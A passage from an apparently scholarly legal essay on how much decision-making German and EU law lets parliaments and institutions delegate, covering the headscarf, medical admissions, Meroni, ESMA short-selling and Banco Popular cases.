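However, the doctrine only determines when parliament must legislate, and parliaments may deal with a controversy whenever they want. The parliaments of Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate told the Court that they had discussed the reform several times, and the one in Rhineland-Palatinate had not considered a statute necessary. In Schleswig-Holstein, 56.4 per cent of voters rejected the reform in a referendum on 27 September 1998, two months after the judgment, according to the weekly newspaper Jungle World. The referendum shows that voters had a political remedy, but also how far a ministry could depart from what most of them wanted without deciding anything "essential".

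### The teacher's headscarf

A few years later the Court reviewed a measure that affected far fewer people. A woman born in Kabul, a German citizen since 1995, had passed both state examinations for teachers. In 1998 the school authority in Stuttgart refused to appoint her, considering her personally unsuited to the job because she intended to wear a headscarf in class. Baden-Württemberg's civil service act required the authority to appoint people by aptitude, qualifications and professional achievement, regardless of their belief, and contained no rule about religious clothing. Three administrative courts upheld the refusal in turn.

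The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) disagreed with them in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 24 September 2003* (2003). It accepted that the state's religious neutrality, the parents' right to educate their children and the pupils' own freedom of faith could all count in favour of banning teachers from wearing a headscarf. But the Basic Law guarantees freedom of faith without a clause that allows statutes to restrict it. Any limits must therefore come from the constitution itself, and the state also needs a sufficiently definite statute to impose them.

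The word "aptitude" was not definite enough to justify excluding applicants because a teacher's clothing might influence pupils or cause conflicts with parents. The Court regarded this as only an abstract danger. If the state wanted to exclude applicants who had not tried to influence children, it needed a specific statute. The legislature had to look for a compromise in a public process, and the *Länder* could reach different results depending on their school traditions and the religions of their inhabitants. The Court added that growing religious diversity could be a reason to redefine how much religion the state permits in schools.

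Five judges supported this decision and three (Jentsch, Di Fabio and Mellinghoff) opposed it, according to German History Intersections' *The Federal Constitutional Court's "Headscarf Verdict" (September 24, 2003)*. The dissenters argued that a person who becomes a civil servant takes the side of the state and cannot rely on fundamental rights in office as a private citizen can. In their view, a teacher's duty of neutrality followed directly from the Basic Law, so the authority did not need a new statute to apply it. The Federal Government had made a similar argument to the Court. The dissenters also criticised the majority for leaving the underlying constitutional question to the legislature when the Court could have answered it.

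The two groups of judges thus disagreed before they reached the question of how severe the interference was. The majority started with an individual whom the state forced to choose between her profession and a religious duty she considered binding, while the dissenters started with an official who would exercise the state's authority over children. On that view, the state interfered with her much less.

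In both the spelling reform case and the university admissions case, the authorities relied on a broadly worded statute, the first about basic knowledge and skills and the second about aptitude. The Court accepted the broad wording for a reform that affected every schoolchild, but rejected it for a refusal that affected a small number of university applicants. The severity of the effect on each applicant evidently mattered more than the number of people affected.

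Several *Länder* then passed laws banning teachers from wearing headscarves. In 2015 the other of the Court's two panels, the First Senate, held that a blanket ban was unconstitutional, as the case note *One Court, Two Voices* explains. A parliament that takes an essential decision itself must still respect the fundamental rights involved.

### Who gets to study medicine

For the winter semester of 2017/18, German universities received 43,184 applications for 9,176 places to study medicine. After setting some places aside for special groups, such as cases of hardship, a central foundation gave 20 per cent of the rest to the applicants with the best *Abitur* (the school-leaving examination). Another 20 per cent went to those who had waited longest, by then about 15 semesters. The universities allocated the other 60 per cent through their own procedures and were largely free to choose and combine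 the criteria.

An administrative court in Gelsenkirchen doubted that these rules were constitutional and referred them to the Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. Its *Order of the First Senate of 19 December 2017* (2017) held that the choice of selection criteria was essential. Nobody can become a doctor without a medical degree, so the criteria largely determine who may enter the profession. Parliament therefore has to define them itself "as regards their nature" (*ihrer Art nach*) and draw up an exhaustive list.

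Universities may choose among the criteria on that list and specify the details, partly because the Basic Law protects academic freedom. For example, if the statute permits aptitude tests, a university may put more physics or more text comprehension into its own test. But it may not award points for playing in an orchestra if the statute does not mention music. The Court held that universities have no "autonomous right to invent criteria" and declared unconstitutional the provisions in Bavaria and Hamburg that had given them one. It left open whether specialised courses might need less regulation.

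The Court also required standardised and structured tests and interviews that measure only aptitude. Parliament does not have to design these procedures itself. A statute need only oblige the universities to standardise and structure them transparently. The existing laws did not do that, which left applicants with little protection against arbitrary or discriminatory interviews.

Other parts of the order concern equal treatment and would bind parliament even if it wrote every detail itself. Parliament may not rely on a single criterion that predicts aptitude poorly or covers only part of it. Some criterion besides the *Abitur* grade must carry significant weight for a sufficient share of places. Where universities use the grade, the law must correct for different marking standards among the *Länder*. Parliament must also monitor whether rising marks make small differences between top grades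 meaningless.

The central allocation by grades was also flawed because applicants could name only six universities, and their order of preference took priority over their grades. Someone could therefore lose a place to an applicant with worse grades because of an unlucky choice of cities. The Court saw no practical reason for the six-university limit in the central procedure, since computers could handle longer lists. It accepted the same limit in the universities' own procedures, where staff had to assess applicants within a few months.

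Of the older German cases, this one most resembles a case about an allocation algorithm. A central office ranked tens of thousands of people by fixed criteria, and universities used further criteria to select from the same group. The Court's distinction between inventing a criterion and specifying one can also apply to a computer program. The decision is less helpful on how to weight criteria, because the Court limited how much certain criteria may count but did not require parliament to write a complete formula.

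In its 1981 decision on repeating a year, the Court excused parliament from setting the conditions because they were too varied. Aptitude for medicine also takes many forms, and the Court required selection criteria that reflect this, but parliament still had to list the criteria. The stakes were higher for medical applicants, since a rejected applicant may never become a doctor, while a pupil who repeats a year loses time.

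### Is "essential" whatever the Court calls essential?

Critics of the doctrine say that a matter is essential if the Constitutional Court calls it essential. The Bundestag's research service does not go that far, but concluded in 2015 that no clear criteria exist and that the answer depends on the field. This is a serious problem for a legislature, which needs the answer before it passes a law but may not get it from the Court until many years later.

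Starck, a German constitutional lawyer, had already criticised the doctrine's foundations around 1980. The Court had relied mainly on democracy and the rule of law to extend the statutory reservation from interferences to state benefits. He considered these principles too general and ambivalent to support such an extension reliably. The administration also has democratic legitimacy in a parliamentary system, so democracy does not automatically favour a statute over an ordinance. The Court itself had used a similar argument in the Kalkar case.

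The disputes over spelling and headscarves support the critics. Higher administrative courts reached different results on the same spelling reform within a few months. In the headscarf case, three courts saw no need for a more specific statute, but the constitutional judges decided by five to three that one was needed. Since experienced judges who knew the doctrine well disagreed, a ministry's lawyers could hardly have been certain of the outcome in advance.

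Defenders of the doctrine reply that it works as a sliding scale of severity, and that decided cases gradually show where particular measures belong on it. Courts make other vague terms, such as "reasonable care" in accident law, usable in the same way. A driver's lawyer, for example, can find hundreds of judgments about icy roads.

Staupe's *Parlamentsvorbehalt und Delegationsbefugnis* (1986), a study of the doctrine focused on school law, treats severity as such a scale. It proposes replacing the single word "essential" with a catalogue of criteria, some of which are missing from the list discussed in connection with Kalkar, such as whether a rule introduces something new or distributes a shortage. Staupe applies the criteria to individual school matters, including class sizes, detention and the approval of textbooks. He also considers alternatives to a substantive test, such as stronger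 rights for the parliamentary opposition. These rights could help in a dispute like the one about spelling, because the opposition could bring a controversial rule before parliament without a court having to classify it first.

The sliding scale works best for measures that affect the same right. Almost anyone would rank expulsion as more serious than repeating a year, and exclusion from the medical profession as more serious than both. The scale is less useful for comparing different rights, because there is no common unit for measuring a parent's interest in familiar spelling and a teacher's interest in following her religion. The ranking also doesn't show exactly how serious a measure must be before it requires a statute rather than an ordinance.

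Precedents reduce this uncertainty considerably where they exist. In 2017 the Bundesverfassungsgericht relied on its own 1972 judgment on university admissions, which had already required the legislature to determine the nature of the selection criteria, so Bavaria and Hamburg had decades of warning. The judges were divided over the spelling reform and the teacher's headscarf, for which no comparable precedent existed. The doctrine is therefore fairly predictable for familiar measures but much less so for new ones. A cautious parliament can regulate more than the Court requires, as Hesse has done with repeating a year, but each later change to those provisions needs a new statute.

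## Scrap metal and short selling: how much discretion an EU agency may have

German judges look mainly at how severely a rule affects people's rights. When the EU gives an agency a power, the EU's Court of Justice asks how much discretion the agency gets. Discretion sounds easier to measure, because a lawyer can check the enabling law for what the agency may do and on what conditions.

The rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 dispute about the price of scrap metal, in which the Court refused to let two bodies in Brussels set the rate of a levy. The Court first applied the rule to a modern EU agency in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged a power of the securities authority ESMA to temporarily ban bets on falling share prices. The Court upheld that power, even though it let ESMA stop a whole type of trade.

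### Sharing the cost of imported scrap

In the early 1950s, steel companies in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, could not buy enough scrap at home and had to import it at higher prices. The High Authority, the Community's executive and predecessor of today's Commission, wanted to stop the price of local scrap from rising to the import level. A voluntary arrangement among the companies proved inadequate, so in March 1954 the High Authority set up a compulsory one. Importers were reimbursed for the difference between the two prices, and companies that used scrap funded this by paying a contribution on each tonne they bought.

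The details of the calculation affected how much each company paid or received, as an invented example shows. Steel companies buy 100 tonnes of scrap, 80 of them at home for 40 francs a tonne and 20 abroad for 60. The importers get back 20 francs a tonne, or 400 francs in all, and a contribution of 4 francs on each of the 100 tonnes covers the cost. If whoever does the calculation instead puts the average home price at 35 francs, the refund rises to 25 francs a tonne and the contribution to 5. Every company then contributes a quarter more, and those that import the most scrap benefit.

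The High Authority left two bodies under Belgian private law, the Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalisation Fund, to work out these sums. They set the rate of contribution and asked each company for its share. If a company did not pay, the High Authority could issue an enforceable decision against it.

The High Authority issued two such decisions on 24 October 1956, against two Italian sister companies called Meroni, and the companies asked the Court to annul them. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, went through the case files and found that the dispute became one about delegation only later. Meroni mainly wanted to know why it owed about 55 million lire, since the High Authority had stated the sum without explaining the calculation. It also objected that companies learned the final rate months too late to allow for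 it in their own prices. It accused the Brussels bodies of setting the average price of local scrap too low and that of imported scrap too high, at the expense of small companies. Patrin points out that Meroni may have exaggerated this harm. But an association founded by large Italian steel companies collected the Italian data, so Meroni had good reason to ask who was doing the calculations.

### "Without being able to add anything"

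The High Authority's first defence was that it simply adopted the figures from Brussels "without being able to add anything thereto", and that explaining them would have meant interfering in another body's powers. Meroni replied that, if so, nobody could contest the figures, and the Brussels bodies had more power than the High Authority, whose decisions companies could challenge in court.

The High Authority then changed its argument, maintaining that its own general decision contained all the criteria and that the Brussels bodies only carried out a simple calculation. Patrin's *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (2021) links the change to Alberto Trabucchi, a professor of private law who had just joined the defence. The Court had to ask for the formulas repeatedly, which made the new argument less convincing.

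Karl Roemer, the Advocate General (an independent adviser who recommends how the Court should decide), had no objection in principle to delegating powers to a private body, but he argued that the companies had lost their legal protection. The High Authority had given the Brussels bodies no criteria by which anyone could review the rate, and had not required them to state reasons or publish data. He therefore recommended annulment, and the Court annulled both decisions.

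The missing reasons were enough to decide the case, but the Court also considered what the High Authority may delegate at all. It said that delegating "clearly defined executive powers" changes little if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria set by the delegating authority. Delegating a wide discretion, however, brings about "an actual transfer of responsibility", because the recipient's choices replace those of the delegating authority.

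Lawyers have turned the judgment into a test with roughly four conditions:

- The delegating body must itself hold the power and must transfer it expressly. It cannot release the recipient from duties that it would have had to observe itself, such as giving reasons.
- The power must be executive and clearly defined.
- The delegating body must supervise how the recipient uses the power, and courts must be able to review it against objective criteria.
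- The power must not include a discretion so wide that the recipient could make economic policy.

The scrap scheme failed the first condition because the High Authority had to state reasons and publish data, while the Brussels bodies did not. It failed the last condition because the Court regarded their decisions as choices of economic policy. When the bodies chose which prices went into an average, they also decided, within limits, which companies paid for the others.

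The Court found the scheme unlawful even though the High Authority supervised it. According to the legal scholar Chamon, cited in Simoncini's *Eroding Meroni* (2025), the High Authority had an observer with a veto on the board of the Brussels bodies. The question of whether a right to object is enough came up again when the EU arranged the sale of Banco Popular.

The conditions also depend on one another. A judge can review a rate only if there are rules for setting it, so a vague power escapes judicial review even when its recipient gives detailed reasons. In this respect the test resembles Article 80(1) of the Basic Law. But German law requires more precise rules for more serious interferences, and *Meroni* has no such scale. Under its wording, even a power to set a trivial fee at will would fail, unless trivial fees do not count as economic policy.

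### Institutional balance

The Court justified the limit by citing Article 3 of the Coal and Steel Treaty, which listed the Community's objectives. Some of these could conflict, as regular supply and low prices might in a shortage. Reconciling them takes real discretion, and the treaty had given this task to the Community's institutions, each within its own powers. The Court called the resulting "balance of powers" a fundamental guarantee for the companies subject to the treaty, and this guarantee would be ineffective if a body the treaty had not created could exercise that discretion.

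This idea is now known as institutional balance, which requires each EU institution to act within the powers the treaties give it and respect those of the others. According to Simoncini, it protects the distribution of powers in a system without the kind of separation of powers found in the member states.

Neither party had raised the idea of a balance, and Patrin found it nowhere in the files except in the final judgment. The judges said little about what the balance was meant to protect, and lawyers still disagree about it. Chamon, in *EU agencies*, written in 2010, argues that most later authors misread the case. In his view, the Court was worried about companies that had to obey decisions no judge could review, and the later literature turned this into a rule about how powers are divided among the institutions. He adds that the Commission had its own reasons to favour a strict reading,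 which kept agencies from becoming its rivals.

If the balance protects companies, an agency can safely have more discretion once people can challenge it in court. If the balance reserves policy choices for the institutions, better access to the courts is not enough, because a judge can annul an agency's choice but cannot make the Commission or Parliament choose instead. The judgment partly supports both readings. It describes the balance as a guarantee for companies, but it also rules out wide discretion and makes no exception for well-supervised bodies. Chamon relies on this second passage against authors who want to reconcile *Meroni* with discretionary powers by adding more controls.

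### Romano, and the agencies that came anyway

In 1981 the Court added another limit in *Romano*. It held that a body such as the administrative commission on social security for migrant workers, which had no basis in the treaty, could not adopt "acts having the force of law". European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) explains that the lack of judicial supervision was an important reason, as it had been in *Meroni*. Because this limit is separate from *Meroni*'s limit on discretion, a body with almost no discretion could still break the *Romano* rule by issuing a binding general rule, such as a fixed table of exchange rates.

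Both cases attracted little attention until the EU began to create agencies in large numbers. Chamon counts two from the 1970s, eleven from the 1990s and sixteen from the 2000s. Some clearly did more than advise. The EU trade mark office, for example, made decisions that bound the companies applying to it.

Other agencies had great influence without formal power. The aviation safety agency EASA published specifications for aircraft parts. Manufacturers did not legally have to follow them, but only those that did could be reasonably certain of getting a certificate, which EASA also issued. This was hard to reconcile with the aim of *Meroni*. Because the specifications were not binding, manufacturers who disagreed with them had few ways to challenge them in court, so the formal restriction on EASA's powers weakened their legal protection.

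The Court cited *Meroni* in 2005, in disputes about staff rules at the European Central Bank and about the Commission's powers. Neither dispute involved an EU agency, so nobody knew until 2014 how strictly the Court would apply the test to agencies.

### A power to ban short selling

Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping the price will fall. A trader might borrow a share, sell it for 100 euros, buy one back for 80 a week later, return it and keep the 20 euros, less costs. If many traders short the same bank's shares during a panic, they may push the price down further and frighten the bank's depositors and lenders.

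After the financial crisis, the EU adopted Regulation 236/2012 to harmonise the rules on short selling. National authorities remained mainly responsible for intervening, but Article 28 gave ESMA a power of last resort. ESMA could prohibit short selling or impose conditions on it if there was a threat to the orderly functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the EU's financial system. Its measures were legally binding and could address individual market participants directly. They also prevailed over those of national regulators, as *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* points out.

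The United Kingdom asked the Court in May 2012 to annul Article 28. Its main arguments were:

- ESMA had received a very large discretion of a political nature, contrary to *Meroni*.
- ESMA could adopt general binding rules, contrary to *Romano*.
- Articles 290 and 291 TFEU left no room for giving ESMA such a power.
- Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market, was the wrong legal basis.

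Advocate General Jääskinen recommended annulment in September 2013. He thought the emergency powers went beyond harmonisation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation* (2013). His objection was about what the EU could do under Article 114 and did not settle how much discretion an agency may have.

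### The conditions that satisfied the Court

On 22 January 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the British challenge on every point. Its press release on the judgment, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency* (2014), lists the conditions that in the Court's view kept ESMA's discretion within bounds. Some of these conditions leave ESMA much more choice than others.

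| Requirement | Choice left to ESMA |
|---|---|
| A threat to markets or financial stability, with cross-border implications | Considerable, because ESMA has to judge how a crisis may develop |
| National authorities have not acted, or have not dealt with the threat adequately | None on whether they acted, some on what is adequate |
| ESMA takes into account how far the measure addresses the threat or helps national authorities monitor it | Considerable, because ESMA has to predict how traders will react |
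| No risk of regulatory arbitrage (traders moving business to wherever the rules are laxer) | Some |
| No harm to market efficiency out of proportion to the benefits | Considerable, because ESMA has to weigh unlike things |
| ESMA consults the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, and notifies the national authorities concerned | None on whether to do it |
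| ESMA reviews the measure at least every three months | None on the deadline |

The Commission could also adopt delegated acts specifying when a threat exists. The Court took this as a further sign that the legislature had defined ESMA's powers in detail. One could also take it as a sign that the regulation itself had not defined them fully, although the Commission, which fills the gap, is a treaty institution.

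The Court therefore concluded that the powers were precisely delineated and that courts could review their use against the legislature's objectives. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), a note from the chambers whose barristers had represented the United Kingdom, observes that the Court had to stress how narrow the power was to uphold it. So although the United Kingdom lost the case, it could still use the judgment against a broader power.

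The Court dealt with *Romano* much more quickly. It reasoned that ESMA could adopt acts of general application because the TFEU now expressly permits agencies to do so. The treaty provisions in question allow people to challenge agencies' acts, including general ones, before the EU courts, and have done so since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009. They remove the worry about judicial review that had been important in *Romano*. It is less clear that they also settle who may give an agency the power to make such rules, because a right to challenge an act does not establish where the power to adopt it came from. Simoncini finds this part of the judgment underdeveloped.

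On Articles 290 and 291, the Court held that Article 28 should not be read in isolation. It belonged to a set of rules that empowered national authorities and ESMA to deal with threats to financial stability, in a field that requires specific technical and professional expertise. The Court thus did not treat the two treaty articles as a complete list of permitted recipients. The Basic Law is stricter on this point, since the list of recipients in Article 80(1) is closed.

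The Court also disagreed with its Advocate General on Article 114. It held that the legislature may use this article to empower an agency, even one that addresses decisions to private traders, as long as the purpose is to harmonise internal market rules.

### How much the test changed

Under *Meroni*, a lawyer would have advised an agency to avoid anything that looked like discretion. Since the ESMA judgment, a lawyer would say that an agency may exercise discretion if the legislature limits it with objective criteria and courts can review the result. Simoncini reads the judgment as accepting some discretion where a task requires a high degree of professional expertise.

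ESMA can have wide discretion in deciding whether to ban short selling. If shares in several European banks fell by 15 per cent in a week, short sellers might be spreading panic about healthy banks, or they might have noticed bad loans that the banks had concealed. A ban would help in the first case, but in the second it would keep useful information out of the share price and mislead people who kept buying the shares. ESMA would have to decide quickly which explanation was more likely and then weigh the danger to the financial system against the harm to investors, and two competent and honest boards could reach opposite decisions.

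This resembles the reconciling of conflicting objectives that the Court described in 1958. ESMA has to balance stability against efficiency, much as the High Authority had to balance supply against prices. If anything, the Brussels bodies had less to decide than ESMA, since they could not abolish the scrap trade and most of their work was arithmetic, although the choice of averages mattered to the companies.

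The two cases differ mainly in their safeguards. The scrap companies did not know the formula, and the High Authority told them that nobody could revise the results. A trader subject to a short-selling ban can read in the regulation what ESMA had to consider, challenge the ban in court, and expect ESMA to review it within three months.

### A sensible update or an erosion?

Those who defend the judgment start from these safeguards. *Meroni* prevented the High Authority from moving executive powers beyond political or legal control, according to the *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), a legal opinion on the judgment and its importance for the EU's planned system for failing banks. On this reading, the Court interpreted the old cases in light of their facts and the changes made by the Treaty of Lisbon. The Brussels bodies were private and stood outside the Community's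 structure, whereas ESMA is an EU body that the legislature created by regulation. Solicitors Journal's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* adds that delegating technical fields to agencies has become commonplace since the two older judgments. Common practice is a weak legal argument by itself, but suddenly enforcing the 1958 wording would have cast doubt on many agencies that companies and national authorities relied on.

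This defence is strong if Chamon is right about *Meroni*'s original purpose. Roemer, too, would probably have accepted the scrap scheme if the High Authority had attached criteria, reasons and publication duties to it. On that reading, the Court in 2014 preserved the rule's purpose while dropping a prohibition that had become stricter than that purpose required.

The critics answer that the prohibition was part of the rule. Simoncini describes an erosion in two stages. First, the legislature worked around *Meroni* in practice. For example, the EU's financial authorities draft technical standards that the Commission formally adopts, and the procedure leaves the Commission little freedom to change them. Then the Court relaxed the rule itself in the ESMA case, and later judgments on failing banks changed it again. Simoncini does not regard every discretionary power as illegitimate. She sees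 no significant transfer of responsibility when an agency stays within the legislature's priorities and policy choices. She objects that the Court kept distinguishing political from technical tasks, although critics doubt that anyone can separate them, and did not explain which discretionary choices count as non-political.

*The European Court of Justice selling us short?* calls the judgment disappointing because it is brief and does not fully engage with the Advocate General's arguments. Other commentators summarised by Patrin object that the conditions are too vague to limit agencies. The subtitle of another article, *The ESMA-Short Selling Case*, refers to a new delegation doctrine built on the "remnants" of *Meroni* and *Romano*.

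The critics describe the change more accurately, because a judge who took the 1958 wording literally could hardly have approved a power that requires ESMA to weigh financial stability against market efficiency. But the defenders have the better argument for the result, at least on legal protection, since a trader today has remedies that Meroni lacked.

The value of those remedies depends on how closely courts review an agency's decisions. In the *Schräder* case of 2008, the EU's plant variety office had refused to protect a plant because it was not distinct enough from known varieties. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, granted the office wide discretion in complex assessments and limited its own review accordingly. It cited earlier judgments about the Commission, as Chamon notes, and did not ask whether an agency should have the same discretion. If judges reviewed a short-selling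 ban this way, they would check whether ESMA had consulted the right bodies and considered the listed factors, but would seldom question how it had weighed them. A legislature could then satisfy the test by adding more factors to the list, even though a longer list can give an agency more ways to justify whatever it prefers.

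## The sale of Banco Popular: when approval counts as a decision

ESMA can ban short selling on its own authority, within criteria set by the legislature. For failing banks, the legislature instead chose to have an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, draw up a plan that needs the Commission's approval. This leaves the wide discretion with a treaty institution, as the Meroni doctrine requires, but only if the Commission actually exercises that discretion.

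The Board first used its powers in June 2017, when it sold Banco Popular, the parent of Spain's sixth largest banking group, for one euro. The Commission approved the sale 77 minutes after receiving the final plan.

### The night of 6 June

Banco Popular's customers had been withdrawing money since February 2017, when the bank reported a loss of almost €3.5 billion for the previous year. In April it began looking for a buyer. On 31 May Reuters reported that the bank might have to be wound down, and the withdrawals grew. On 5 June the bank asked the Bank of Spain for emergency loans twice in one day. It received part of the money before the Bank of Spain said it could provide no more.

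*Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022), a judgment of the General Court of the European Union in one of the later lawsuits, gives a detailed timetable of what followed. On 6 June the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's most important banks, found that Banco Popular was "failing or likely to fail" because by the next day it would be unable to pay its debts. The bank's directors agreed. The ECB's finding made resolution possible, a procedure that replaces ordinary insolvency when a bank's collapse would endanger its essential services or other banks.

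The Board had prepared for this by hiring the accounting firm Deloitte in May to value the bank and, on 3 June, instructing the Spanish resolution authority to approach five possible buyers. Two declined, the ECB excluded another, and BBVA dropped out on 6 June, which left only Santander. Its offer of one euro arrived at 3.12 a.m. on 7 June. The Board sent its resolution scheme to the Commission at 5.13, and the Commission endorsed it at 6.30, half an hour before the markets opened.

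The shareholders lost everything when the Board cancelled the bank's entire share capital, which had a nominal value of €2,098,429,046. The Board also converted the "additional Tier 1" instruments, a risky kind of bond meant to absorb losses, into shares and cancelled those too. It converted the somewhat safer Tier 2 instruments into the new shares that Santander bought for one euro. Depositors lost nothing. Simoncini writes that investors lost over 3 million euros and that the Commission's approval took less than an hour, but the court's record shows a far larger loss and a somewhat longer approval.

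Deloitte's best estimate of the whole bank's value was minus €2 billion, within a range from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion, so the nominal value doesn't show what the shares were still worth. Under EU law, investors can claim compensation if a resolution costs them more than ordinary insolvency would have. The Board decided in 2020 that this one had not. The General Court upheld that decision in November 2023 and found no manifest errors in the valuation, as Euronews (2023) reported. But investors who had sued Banco Popular before the resolution can enforce the resulting rights against Santander, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banco Popular* (2025), a press release on a later judgment.

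### Who decides under the regulation

Regulation 806/2014 sets three conditions for a resolution. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, which the ECB normally assesses. There must be no reasonable prospect that a private solution or supervisory action would save it in time. Resolution must also be necessary in the public interest, meaning it would protect financial stability, depositors or public funds better than ordinary insolvency. If the Board considers all three conditions met, it adopts a scheme that specifies the tools, such as a sale, and any use of a common resolution fund.

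The Commission then has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary aspects. It cannot itself object that resolution is not in the public interest, but within 12 hours it may propose that the Council do so. The Council also takes part in the decision when the Commission wants a material change in the amount taken from the fund. After an objection, the Board generally has eight hours to amend the scheme in line with the reasons given. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, however, the bank is not resolved and national insolvency law applies instead.

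*Meroni* shaped this procedure. In the Commission's original proposal, the Commission itself would have placed a bank under resolution, and the Board would have worked within a framework set by the Commission. The Council's Legal Service objected in October 2013 that even this gave the Board too much discretion in using the resolution tools. It suggested either making the rules more precise or involving an EU institution in the Board's decisions. The legislature mainly chose the second option. In the enacted version, the Board drafts and adopts the whole scheme, and the Commission has the final say on it.

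Recker (2018), in a master's thesis written before the courts had ruled, argued that this was not enough because the Commission's deadlines were very short and a scheme could take effect if nobody objected, which left the delegating authority without effective control. The German Climate Act had a similar weakness, since it treated the Bundestag's silence as consent to an ordinance. In the Banco Popular case, though, the Commission expressly endorsed the scheme, and the dispute was about how much weight that endorsement carried.

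### "Rubber-stamped"

Investors brought about 100 actions, and the General Court treated five as test cases. In one of them, the fund managers Algebris and Anchorage accused the Commission of having "rubber-stamped" the scheme. They argued that the Commission's financial services department should have studied the scheme and sent a recommendation to the commissioners' offices, the other departments and the legal service, with time for objections. In their view, nobody could have done all this properly in 77 minutes. The Commission had also given hardly any reasons of its own, stating that it agreed with the scheme, and in particular with the Board's reasons why resolution was in the public interest.

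On 1 June 2022 the General Court agreed with the investors that the Commission would have unlawfully handed its discretion to the Board if it had merely validated the scheme without assessing its discretionary aspects. But the judges thought the investors had started counting the Commission's review time too late. Commission representatives had attended Board meetings since 24 May, and from 30 May, by the Commission's account, its staff met the Board every day. Its experts had drawn up a template for the scheme and were at the Board's offices on 6 June to help with the drafting. Emails showed that the Commission had received drafts at 6.59 that evening and at 12.33 the next morning.

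By 5.13, therefore, the Commission already knew the bank's problems and the essential content of the scheme. The Court considered it irrelevant that the earlier discussions had not covered the final wording. The 24 hours the regulation allowed were a maximum, useful mainly at weekends. A bank that failed on a Tuesday needed a solution before Wednesday's opening.

This evidence refutes the claim that the Commission's staff first saw the plan at 5.13, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission itself made a decision. The 12.33 draft arrived more than two and a half hours before Santander's offer, so it could not have contained the actual price. The staff who attended the meetings were not the commissioners, in whose name the Commission acts. If the investors described the written procedure correctly, the commissioners approved the scheme by not objecting. Commission experts also helped draft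 the plan, and people who help write a plan understand it well but are less likely to find fault with it.

The General Court held that the Commission did not have to give its own reasons and could simply state that it agreed with the scheme and the Board's reasons for it, according to *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the five judgments. The investors had few other ways of finding out why they had lost their money. The General Court also held that the Board and the Commission did not have to hear them beforehand, because a hearing would have slowed the procedure and endangered financial stability, and that they had no right to see the complete file afterwards.

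Simoncini reports that two legal scholars were unconvinced. Chamon pointed out that the High Authority's observer had not saved the scrap scheme in 1958, even with a veto. Brito Bastos objected that if the Commission only refers to the Board's reasons, a reader can't tell whether it exercised its discretion or merely confirmed the Board's decision.

Brito Bastos's objection is harder to answer than Chamon's comparison, which is less exact because the Commission did more than send an observer and the regulation lets it impose changes. The Commission could easily have written a few paragraphs on why it preferred this sale to the alternatives. Its staff had written internal reports on the preparations since 22 May, so it presumably had enough material to do so.

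### Only the endorsement counts

The General Court had also allowed investors to sue the Board directly over the scheme, without challenging the Commission's endorsement. The Commission appealed on this point, although the investors had lost on everything else. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Commission's favour on 18 June 2024, in *Commission v SRB*.

The Court of Justice held that the Board's scheme became binding only through the Commission's endorsement, so anyone challenging a resolution must sue the Commission. The General Court had separated the Board's technical work from the Commission's discretion, but the Court of Justice found the two "inextricably linked", both in establishing whether the conditions are met and in choosing the tools. When the Commission endorses a scheme in its entirety, it is therefore responsible for all of it, including the technical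 parts.

The Court also explained why the arrangement satisfied *Meroni*. In the 1958 case, the High Authority had kept only the power to refuse approval, which did not prevent a transfer of responsibility. Under the regulation, the Commission and the Council can also replace the Board's assessment with their own, and the Board must then rewrite the scheme accordingly. The wide discretion that must stay with the institutions concerns, in particular, the "fundamental issues of the policy area", which require reconciling conflicting objectives. In a bank resolution, these include financial stability, the budgets of the member states and the interests of shareholders and creditors.

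This solution has advantages. Investors know whom to sue, and they can challenge the Board's scheme as part of their case against the Commission. The Commission cannot disclaim responsibility for the Board's figures, as the High Authority first did for the figures from Brussels. Having to defend the whole scheme in court also gives the Commission good reason to read it carefully. And the Board's specialists can do work that the Commission could hardly repeat overnight.

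However, the judgment settles who is responsible without showing who made the decision. The Court treats the Commission as having adopted the information and grounds in the scheme because it approved the scheme, and it would do so even if the officials had not studied them at all. Its reasoning rests much more on the Commission's powers than on what the Commission did that night, whereas the General Court had at least asked for evidence.

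Some people also fall outside this protection. In May 2025 the Court ruled on an appeal by Sberbank of Russia in another resolution case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), Sberbank could challenge neither the Board's scheme, which was only a preparatory act, nor the endorsement, which did not concern the bank directly. Mondaq's *No Standing Without Direct Legal Effect* traces the ruling on the scheme to *Commission v SRB*. Banco Popular's investors got a full hearing against the Commission, so the gap does not affect everyone who loses money. But when only one act can be challenged, people who lack standing to challenge it have no remedy.

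### Value judgments in technical work

Simoncini traces the problem to the line between technical and political questions. Complex technical assessments need expertise, but they "are not neutral" and may require value judgments. An agency given only technical tasks on paper will therefore make some policy choices in practice.

Deloitte's valuation of the bank ranged from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion because so little was known about its assets at short notice. A cautious valuer protects the buyer and the resolution fund at the shareholders' expense, and no accounting formula determines how cautious to be when the data are poor. The Board's plan of December 2016 had preferred a bail-in, which makes creditors bear losses by cutting their claims or turning them into shares, but in June 2017 the Board sold the bank instead. That choice was not purely technical either, because the two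 tools can leave different people owning whatever the bank is later worth.

Still, some assessments are much more factual than others. Whether a bank has enough cash for the next day's payments is close to a question of fact, unlike whether saving it is in the public interest, even though the ECB has to predict how many customers will withdraw their money.

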